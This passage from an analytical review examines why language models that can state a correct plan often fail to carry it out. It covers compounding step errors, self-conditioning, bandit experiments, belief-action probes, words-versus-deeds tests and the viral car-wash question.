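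Both groups of researchers point out that a larger model trained on more of the same records would have the same trouble, because its predictions about the records are already correct. The limit is built into pure prediction, but further training can remove it. Douglas and colleagues illustrate both points with a related flaw, in which a model acts as if a worse player will make its later moves. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the records come from players who chose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, because only a quarter of those who opened with a diamond went on to pick two more. A model that imitates winners will therefore open with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always pick the other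 two diamonds if it opened with one.

The remedy is to retrain the model repeatedly on its own games, again imitating the winners. In this game, the share of diamond openings rises from a third to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths, approaching one. Douglas and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human ratings already trains a model on its own output, so commercial assistants have had some of this kind of training.

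The false-evidence problem also matters less when the model can learn what the expert knew from its own observations. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when those observations are informative enough. For example, if a user mentions the author's name, the model doesn't have to guess it, and an agent that opens the box will see the frog inside.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found that imitation alone can teach a learner to experiment and use the results. Their expert faced five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. The expert first changed each variable in turn, then used what it had learned to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained an imitator on records of the expert, without rewards, and left out every case in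 which D affected E. They then tested the imitator on cases where changing D was the best way to raise E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and scored close to the optimum. It also matched the expert's choices better than several simpler rules did, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far.

They then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, one of three features (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature it was. The prompt included four worked examples, which covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could generalise to the third only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

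The two findings are compatible because Ortega's expert, in the box example, acts on information the learner doesn't have, while Lampinen's expert starts out ignorant and records its whole investigation. The internet contains both kinds of text. A scientific paper or a debugging account reports what someone tried and what happened, while a recipe may omit everything the cook checked without thinking. A text-trained model should therefore do better at tasks where people write down how they found things out. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim more than this. Their causal systems were small, they selected the prompt examples for good performance, and they expect training on a model's own actions to give more robust strategies.

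### Small errors over many steps

Another argument needs only arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its steps are independent and it can never undo an error, then it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it finishes half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Success on a 50-step task |
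|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 95% |

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning in 2023 to argue that models which generate one token after another are doomed, since pᵗ falls towards zero as t grows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can manage. Raising that accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model manage tasks ten times as long.

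The table also bears on a dispute about how abilities appear. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps are a "mirage" produced by the scoring. The last column shows how this could happen, since success on the whole task jumps from 8% to 61% as accuracy per step rises from 0.95 to 0.99.

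Scoring does not explain every jump in performance. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others.

The scoring effect may matter more for the knowing-doing gap than the real jumps do. Stating a plan can be close to a single step, while carrying it out may take fifty. A model with an accuracy of 0.95 on each step would state the right plan 95% of the time but complete it 8% of the time. At 0.999, the figures would be 99.9% and 95%. If the whole gap arose this way, scale would close it without any new kind of training. That conclusion depends on the formula's assumptions, and Sinha and colleagues tested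 how far real models depart from them.

The researchers put everything each model needed to know in the prompt, which contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

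All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to level off, though each family had at most four sizes. This is good evidence that scale helps with action, because every model had the same plan and facts, and only the execution improved.

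Accuracy also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, and greater size did not prevent this. They call the effect self-conditioning. They suspect that a model trained to find the most likely continuation will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes, which is close to what Ortega and colleagues had described.

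Reasoning did prevent it. Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to write out their thinking were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL training may have shifted the models from continuing text towards getting the answer right, or the harness, by removing earlier reasoning from the record, may have left less to influence the next answer. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns, so the harness can account for at least part of the benefit. Telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results.

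Reasoning made an even larger difference when a model had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without it, no model the researchers tried, including one with a trillion parameters, could add more than about six. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, added 432.

Adding numbers is a long way from running an errand, and a single wrong total counted as failure even if the model later put it right. Work from 2026 looks at agents with tools, where recovery is possible:

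- *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a call to a tool after seeing that very call fail. Copying of the text already in view accounted for 83% of the effect, so a harness could reduce it by reporting the fault without repeating the failed call.
- *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that errors left in an agent's context go with lower success later, even in advanced commercial models. Hard tasks cause both errors and failures, however, so some of this link may come from difficulty alone.
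- *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compared kinds of work. Programming agents often did not notice their mistakes but recovered because the software reported faults. Agents that operated a computer noticed their mistakes and stayed stuck, for want of such reports.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that models correct themselves unreliably when they have only their own judgement, and do better with an outside check. So the assumption that errors are final is too pessimistic for programming and closer to the truth for work with little feedback. An agent with the same accuracy per step will therefore get much further in programming than in work with little feedback.

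### An argument from the architecture

Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about current models that further training might change. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes the stronger claim that the split between explaining and doing is built into transformers trained on next-token prediction, and that scale will not remove it. Zhang's opening example is Claude Sonnet 4, which said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 but correctly explained how to compare decimals.

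The proposed mechanism has three parts. First, a network represents each token by the same list of numbers, called an embedding, in every context. For example, "9.11" can be a decimal, a software version or a date. When Zhang had the model LLaMA2-7B-chat continue "9.11 is a", it produced words such as "day" and "tragedy", but it continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".

Second, Zhang argues that the network has no part that can calculate exactly. Attention can only form weighted averages of its inputs, so it can represent "multiply 43 by 78" but cannot produce 3,354. The feed-forward layers have to do the multiplication. They can approximate it but, according to Zhang, end up storing a patchwork of remembered results. As evidence, Zhang tracked the model's internal state during arithmetic and found that it approached its final form gradually across the layers.

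Third, Zhang argues, like Broersen, that next-token prediction does not connect a model's explanation of a procedure to its execution, but Zhang also looked for this separation inside a model. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, as an equation and as a short story containing the answer. In LLaMA2-7B-chat's internal representations, the instructions formed a separate cluster, while the equations and stories were closer together.

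The evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. An instruction and an equation differ in vocabulary and style, so a network would probably represent them differently even if it used the instruction when calculating. To show a disconnect, one would have to alter the representation of the instruction and find that the calculation stayed the same. A network that carried out a real procedure in stages would also be expected to show gradual convergence across layers. The measurements of instructions and equations come from one model with 7 billion parameters, so they cannot show what happens as models grow.

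Part of the theory is also mistaken. Zhang cites a theorem that a transformer of fixed depth can compute only problems in the class TC⁰ in a single pass, and places multiplication outside that class. But multiplication of whole numbers is known to be in TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule out computing it in a single pass.

Zhang sets aside tools and written reasoning as workarounds for the limit. But Zhang also cites a theorem that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems it could not solve in one pass. For competent action, it matters little whether a model multiplies in its layers, in writing or with a calculator, as long as it does so reliably. Zhang does make the useful prediction that instructions and execution will stay separate even in models trained to reason.

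### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience. Their conclusion is close to that of DAgger's inventors, though they reach it by a different route. They write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" (quoted in VentureBeat), and they want agents to learn continually from data they generate by interacting with their environment. Such data improves as the agent does, whereas the quality of existing human writing is limited by its authors' abilities. They expect the new data eventually to "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

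Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning in this way. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder also consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

The theory supports part of this case. Experience puts the learner in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which removes the quadratic growth in Ross and colleagues' bound. The learner also sees the effects of its own choices, which Ortega's imitator lacked. But neither result requires experience to replace human data. DAgger begins with an expert's demonstrations, and Douglas and colleagues begin with a predictive model and retrain it.

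Those who expect scaling to suffice can reply that text contains a great deal of other people's experience, including their experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues showed on a small scale. A larger model can represent more of this experience, and Sinha and colleagues calculate how small gains per step become large gains in the length of the job a model can complete. They conclude that continued investment in computing power might be worth the cost even if progress appears to be slowing on tests of short tasks.

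The reply is weaker if scaling means only making models larger. Sinha and colleagues also count longer reasoning as scaling, and the models that escaped self-conditioning had been trained with RL to reason. Their results favour larger models but do not show that size alone is enough. The theorems about correction, meanwhile, do not resolve Dreyfus's worry about unfamiliar situations, because ε is the learner's average error over the situations in which it received correction, and its error may be much higher in others.

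## Experiments that compare what a model says with what it does

In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, the prompt gave the models the plan and the facts, so they only had to carry out the plan. In most tasks, an agent has to supply much of both itself, so when it fails, it may not have known the right action, or it may have known it and done something else. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing what the agent said with what it did, if the task is simple enough for them to check both.

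### Slot machines and the UCB rule

One such task is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player chooses among several arms, each of which gives random rewards around an average the player doesn't know, and tries to get the largest total reward from a limited number of pulls. Pulling the arm that has done best so far brings in a decent reward, but an untried arm may be better. Trying a new arm may waste a pull, and what the player learns from it is useful only if enough pulls remain. Researchers measure performance by regret, the reward a player loses by not pulling the best arm every time.

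A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. After t pulls, it assigns each arm a the value

UCB(a) = (average reward from a) + α √(ln t / N(a))

where N(a) is the number of times the player has pulled that arm and α sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the player pulls the arm more often. An arm with a mediocre average can therefore have the highest value if the player has hardly tried it. For an arm that the player has never pulled, N(a) is zero and the bonus counts as infinite. Since the player always pulls the arm with the highest value, the rule leads to one pull of every arm before a second pull of any.

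*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 on this task. Gemma 2 is a family of open models that Google released in 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The arms were coloured buttons, each game lasted 50 presses, and the prompt listed the earlier presses and their rewards. To test the 27-billion-parameter model's knowledge, the researchers told it to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's value and then choose according to those values.

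In the printed example, the model had pressed the blue button four times, the green button seven times and no other button. It used α = √2. The table compares the model's figures with the correct ones.

| Button | Presses | Correct average | Correct UCB value | Model's UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| Any other | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

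The model's arithmetic was poor, but it ranked the buttons correctly. It then stated that green had the highest value and pressed green. It explained afterwards that the untried buttons were "highly prioritized for exploration" but that green's value was high enough to justify another press.

### Right calculation, wrong button

Schmied and colleagues had the model play 64 games, for a total of 3,200 decisions. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest value, even when the figures were slightly off. They called a choice optimal if the model pressed the button with the highest true UCB value, and greedy if it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried when an untried one had a higher value. The percentages below are shares of all decisions.

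| | Optimal choice | Greedy choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The paper reports the share of correct calculations as 87% in one place and 89% in another, while the top row adds up to about 90%. It also reports that greedy choices made up 58% of all decisions. Among the decisions with a correct calculation, 64% were greedy and 24% were optimal.

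The model therefore worked out the right answer about 90% of the time but acted on it only about 22% of the time, a knowing-doing gap of about 68 percentage points. The calculations had some bearing on the choices, since the model chose optimally after 24% of the correct calculations but only 6% of the wrong ones. Telling the model outright that a button with an infinite value is always better than the rest produced similar results.

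The gap is large, but it comes mostly from models settling on one button before they have tried them all. A greedy error is possible only while some button remains untried, because after that the best button the model has tried is also the best overall. A model that settles on green after a few presses repeats the same error on every later press, and each one adds to the 58%. The figure therefore mainly measures how early the model stopped exploring, and shouldn't be read as the chance that a model will ignore its own conclusion in another task.

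The model also may not have ignored its conclusion. In the printed example, it wrote that green had the highest value and then pressed green. Its mistake was in the written reasoning, between the list of values and the conclusion. If the other greedy choices resemble this one, the experiment showed that the model could recite a rule and do the calculations it required, but could not use it. This is close to what Ryle called museum-possession of knowledge.

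### What changed with size

Schmied and colleagues measured this gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap shrinks as models grow. The two smaller models struggled to calculate the values and to mark them in the required format. The researchers did compare model sizes on two related weaknesses.

They call one of these errors frequency bias. They took short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded which button the model favoured next. The 2-billion model favoured the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another button had given a higher reward, while the 27-billion model did so 14% of the time. A system trained to continue text might well copy whatever appears in it most often. The larger model mostly chose the best button it had already tried, which is a less crude mistake.

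The other comparison is of how many of the ten buttons a model tried in 50 presses. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40% of the buttons, while the 9-billion-parameter model and one three times its size both tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. When there were twenty buttons, the larger models tried 45% of them. They did nearly all their exploring in the first ten presses or so, and did not explore further when the game was extended to 100 presses.

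Labelling the arms with numbers instead of colours increased exploration more than scaling from 9 to 27 billion parameters did. With numbered arms, the largest model tried almost 90% of the arms when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. The labels don't change the best strategy, so at least part of the shortfall depended on the task's wording, and it is hard to attribute all of it to a structural limit.

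Models from two other open families, Llama and Qwen 2.5, also stopped exploring early. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters explored more than any other model, but with twenty buttons even the best Llama model tried only 65% of them, and the best Qwen model 35%. In the ten-button game, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters tried about ten percentage points more of the buttons than one with 14 billion. The Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the three models came from different releases.

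Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models, but they leave the most advanced ones to future research. They credit two earlier studies, both from 2024, with observing the gap in more complicated games. In one of those studies, models that were then among the most advanced often barely beat a random opponent at tic-tac-toe. The models in all three studies are now old, and those that Schmied and colleagues tested also lacked the extensive RL training in reasoning that let newer models recover from their own errors in the addition task. A current reasoning model might explore much better and score higher in the button game, but someone would have to repeat the paired measurement to show that the gap had closed.

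### Training, and a remedy that needs none

Schmied and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models played many games, writing out their reasoning before each press, and training reinforced the reasoning and presses that led to high rewards. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried was 12 percentage points higher than before training, although it had declined at first. When a history contained at most ten repetitions of a button, the share of presses that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after many repetitions.

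The smallest model's regret also fell. The paper is inconsistent about the 9-billion-parameter model. The main text reports lower regret after training, but the appendix says the untrained model did better. The researchers suggest that training made the model explore more, which may not help within 50 presses. The gains were clearer at tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against a random opponent, the smallest model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing.

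The paper's abstract concludes that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the experiments support a weaker claim. The trained models were too weak for the paired measurement, so the researchers took it on a model that had not received the training. The conclusion is plausible, because greedy errors can occur only while some buttons are untried and a model that explores more should make fewer of them, but it is still an inference. The researchers also tested the trained models on new games of the same kind, and left changes in the number of buttons or the pattern of rewards for later work. The results therefore do not show whether training on action closes the gap or whether the gap will return in unfamiliar kinds of situation.

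Imitation was more effective than RL. When they trained the smallest model to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, the model's regret became comparable to the rule's, whether the records included the calculations or only the presses. This fits the theory of imitation, because the UCB rule chooses using only the visible record, so the imitator sees everything the expert acted on, which is rarely the case with human experts.

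When the researchers did use RL, small changes to the training made a large difference. Giving the model an extra point for each button it had not yet tried raised the share of buttons it explored from 50% to 70%. When the smallest model was trained with RL but without written reasoning, it barely matched what it had achieved with reasoning before training. Allowing the smallest model 512 tokens of reasoning per press instead of 256 brought it level with the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

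Later work has looked for better ways to train such agents. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes repeatedly training a model on records of low-regret decisions, together with model-generated reasoning. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, give a reason not to rely on regret alone as a measure. Their agents learned to imitate the UCB rule but outperformed it by exploiting known arms more. Since a model can improve its average score by becoming greedier, falling regret does not show that it has learned to explore.

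In the simplest remedy that Schmied and colleagues tried, which requires no training, the software had the model press every button once before it could choose freely. This improved results more than any other aid to exploration they compared. In the first version of the paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) wrote that with this help the 27-billion-parameter model "almost closes the gap" to the UCB rule. They dropped that sentence from the published version but still concluded that models act nearly optimally when they have enough information.

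The model chose well once it had seen the reward from every button, whereas a general inability to turn knowledge into action should have kept it choosing badly. It lacked the tendency to seek information that was missing from the prompt. However, some improvement was guaranteed, because trying every button first removes the kind of error that made up most of the gap.

For the smallest model, a list of legal moves had a similar effect at tic-tac-toe. RL brought its average result against the random opponent to 0.75 with the list, but only 0.45 without it. In both games, the harness did part of the job for the model. That works when the options are few, known in advance and easy to try. Someone who runs a shop has no complete list of suppliers and prices, and finding out what is missing is a large part of the skill the job requires.

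### Inside an agent on a grid

Schmied and colleagues judged what a model knew from what it wrote. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also looked at the numbers inside the network. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model moved up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text characters. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Every prompt showed the whole grid, and a planning program could work out the best moves. The researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

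The researchers trained probes to estimate what the model represented about its situation. A probe is a small program that predicts facts from a network's internal activity, in this case where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The "belief" in the paper's title is the set of probabilities that the probes produced. The researchers also estimated how much the agent valued each state by finding the values that best explained its moves. This technique is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers rewards from behaviour.

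With a belief and a set of values, they could calculate how much a move was expected to lose and divide the loss into two parts:

expected loss = belief-action gap + value of information

Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 40% chance that it is in cell B. Going up is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B, and going left is worth 0.2 in either cell. Given these probabilities, the best choice is to go up, which has an expected value of 0.6. An agent that knew its cell could always get 1, so the information is worth 0.4. If the agent goes left, it gets 0.2 and loses another 0.4 by acting against its own estimated belief. This second loss is the belief-action gap. The total expected loss, compared with an agent that knew its cell and acted on it, is 0.8.

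Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made when forced to move immediately with those it made after reasoning. The last row of the table gives the probes' accuracy on states that were not in their training data.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Probe finds the exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |

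The belief-action gap fell by 43%, so reasoning appears to have brought the model's moves more into line with what it represented. After reasoning, the probes were much worse at finding the agent's cell, and the share of guesses within one cell of the truth fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. The smaller gap therefore does not appear to come from a clearer representation of the agent's position. However, the probes read only the last three tokens before the move, so the model may still have represented the position elsewhere.

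Some of the fall in the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. They fitted the values to the agent's own moves, separately for the two conditions. The fitted values predicted 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. When the values predict moves better, the chosen move more often looks like the best one, which shrinks the gap. A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap, because averaging over many possible cells makes the moves look more alike in value. But the gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the decisions where every probe was right both times, and it fell under every setting the researchers used for an important fitting parameter. It is therefore more credible that the gap fell than that it fell by the measured amount.

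The values are also the agent's apparent preferences, not the planner's, so an agent that consistently preferred to walk away from the goal could have no belief-action gap. As a check, the researchers ran a separate experiment on a four-room layout, using probes to predict either the agent's own moves or the best moves from the same internal activity. The probes predicted the agent's moves 45% of the time and the best moves 96% of the time. The network evidently contained information that pointed to the best move, but a probe's ability to extract it does not show that the network could use it.

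The researchers also questioned the model directly, which gives more direct evidence. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, and the model may have worked this out only when asked. The researchers got a larger sample by tracking the model's preferred move as its reasoning went on. In 161 instances the preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these the model answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly both before and after the change. At least in those 66, a mistake about the walls, the key or the door does not explain why the choice got worse.

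Okcu and colleagues then altered the written reasoning to see whether it controlled the move. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it gave the move that went with the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in that situation only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct changed its preferred move every time when it had given less than 70% probability to the move it eventually made, and 62.5% of the time when it had given that move at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in about 10% of cases.

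These results count against the strongest form of Broersen's claim that nothing connects a chatbot's words with its behaviour. The words this model had just written largely determined its move, even when they described a different situation from the one in the prompt. A strong connection between words and action therefore doesn't guarantee competent action, because the move will usually follow faulty reasoning too.

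The study's main measurements used one model and one layout, with every cell visible and every move fully predictable. It compared the same model with and without reasoning, so it provides no evidence about whether a larger model would have a smaller gap.

### Written tests of words and deeds

Other researchers use written questions to measure both what a model says and what it does. This makes it easy to test many models, but the model then usually chooses among described actions rather than carrying one out.

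Teachers assume that someone who answers certain key questions about a concept understands it, because people who misunderstand it usually get those questions wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) reports that models can answer such questions correctly without understanding the concept, and describes this failure as pervasive. If this is right, many tests designed for people overstate what models can do, and a larger model's higher score on such a test would be weak evidence that it can also use the concept better.

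*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* introduces the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which pairs each question about what a model thinks with one about what it would do. The pairs cover opinions, ethical values, other values, and the application of theory. Inconsistency was widespread across models and in all four areas, so it isn't limited to one model, but it could still shrink as models get larger.

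In the same paper, the researchers trained models on only the word questions or only the deed questions, then tested them on the other kind. The training carried over poorly and unpredictably. They take this as support for their hypothesis that a model's words and choices do not draw on a single shared store of knowledge. Some carry-over does happen, as the earlier finding that training on depressive choices made a model's language more negative shows. Together, the two results suggest that a developer who wants a model to act better should not count on achieving this by training it to make better statements.

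Models show a similar mismatch in social situations. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* introduces the Theory of Mind-to-Action benchmark, in which models cooperate or compete with others. Models often inferred correctly what another party believed or wanted, then chose an action that did not fit the inference. The paper proposes making the model analyse the other party's state of mind before it decides. If changing the order of the steps is enough to correct a choice, the model already had the ability to choose correctly, and the original procedure failed to elicit it.

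For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as work, money and family. For each request, two language models wrote possible actions that expressed ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence. The resulting dataset, ValAct-15k, has 15,000 questions, each with a choice of four actions that express different values. Ten leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, answered the questions and filled in a standard questionnaire about the importance of each value. The researchers also gave the questionnaire and a sample of the questions to each of 55 people, and kept the results from the 47 who had paid attention.

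The questionnaire only weakly predicted the choices of both models and people. The correlation between professed values and the values expressed in choices averaged 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The difference is small, especially since each correlation rests on only ten values.

The tests themselves probably explain part of the weak match. On average, models and people answered the questionnaire similarly (a correlation of 0.91) and made almost identical choices in the scenarios (0.99). Since both groups show the same mismatch, different values may have mattered in the scenarios than in the questionnaire. Someone can care more about benevolence than security and still recommend the secure option to a stranger with debts. People also chose the same option only 69% of the time when a question was repeated, which alone would weaken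 any correlation for them.

Huang and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids this problem by using the same questions for both tests. They first asked four of the models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. When they asked the models to answer as a person who strongly held that value, accuracy fell. Gemini's fell the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. Even this may overstate the gap, since a person who cares strongly about achievement would not put it first in every decision. Where the tests matched most closely, the gap was only a few percentage points, far smaller than in the button game.

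The study does not compare models by size, but in its scenarios the correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, even though the models came from ten companies and differed in design. This suggests that, within this group, being larger or newer made almost no difference to which values a model's choices expressed.

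## Advice for a particular situation: everyday questions and a medical trial

The advice questions that Huang and colleagues took from Reddit had no right answers, so they could show that a model's advice was inconsistent but not that it was bad. In February 2026, a question with a right answer spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The person who first posted it had tried four chat assistants, and all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Models can describe how a car wash works, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the mistake.

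### Fifty metres to the car wash

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". Over ten tries each, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. The test comes from Opper, which sells access to language models and tools for supplying them with context, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable without such tools.

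Larger and newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were never right, as one would expect if scale helped. But the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also failed every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation, never failed.

Some models gave the right answer for reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar chose to drive on the first test because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later tries it chose to walk, despite making the same argument. When Opper later put the question to 26 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite again chose to drive, this time because driving was more comfortable and possibly quicker. That casts some doubt on its earlier perfect score.

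People sometimes get this question wrong too. A polling firm asked 10,000 people, giving them the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others probably answered carelessly, but the question is also arguably ambiguous, since it doesn't specify where the car is or rule out walking over to look at the queue. IBM research scientist Marina Danilevsky, quoted in the company's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sees such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what the user intends, and adds that users would soon tire of a model that always asked for clarification. Still, ambiguity doesn't excuse most of the models' wrong answers. The reason given for walking was usually that it saved time and fuel, not that the car might already be at the car wash.

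Danilevsky also said that the puzzle no longer works because models have since learned it from the internet, but Opper's later poll suggests otherwise. Opper placed the question inside program code, and 15 of the 26 models chose to walk, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 voted "Walk" but ended its explanation with "you must drive it there". If it had to vote before explaining itself, it worked out the right answer only after voting.

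Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for a prompt that would correct the mistake. The study used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran 20 trials per prompt. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt added that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 30% of trials. The rate rose to 85% when the prompt left those facts out but made the model write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. In all 17 successful trials, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures, as getting the person there.

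Jo also challenged the wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked. The model corrected itself in 95% of the trials in which it had seen only the question. The challenge practically gives away the answer, but it adds no new facts, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. Getting it to use that knowledge reliably is harder. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same four-part instruction worked in all 100 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used on its own, but in at most 30% of trials when it was part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products.

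### How distance outweighs the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a model leans towards each answer as well as which one it gives. They took seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly, and calculated the probability of each one-word answer without letting the model write out any reasoning. The score is

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

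A positive score favours walking. At +2.3, for example, the model gives walking about ten times the probability of driving.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. If the need to bring the car governed the decision, the score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. If that need were just one consideration to weigh against the distance, the score would fall as the distance grew, much as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

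s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving.

All seven models followed the second pattern. The curves for the car wash and the coffee shop had nearly the same shape, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. For a car wash 10 metres away, the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters had a score of +4.9, compared with +8.4 for the coffee shop. The need for the car moved the score towards driving, but not enough to change the model's answer.

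The table shows each model's average score for a car wash 100 metres away and the shortest tested distance at which the model favoured driving.

| Model and parameters | Score at 100 m | Drives to the car wash from | Drives for coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
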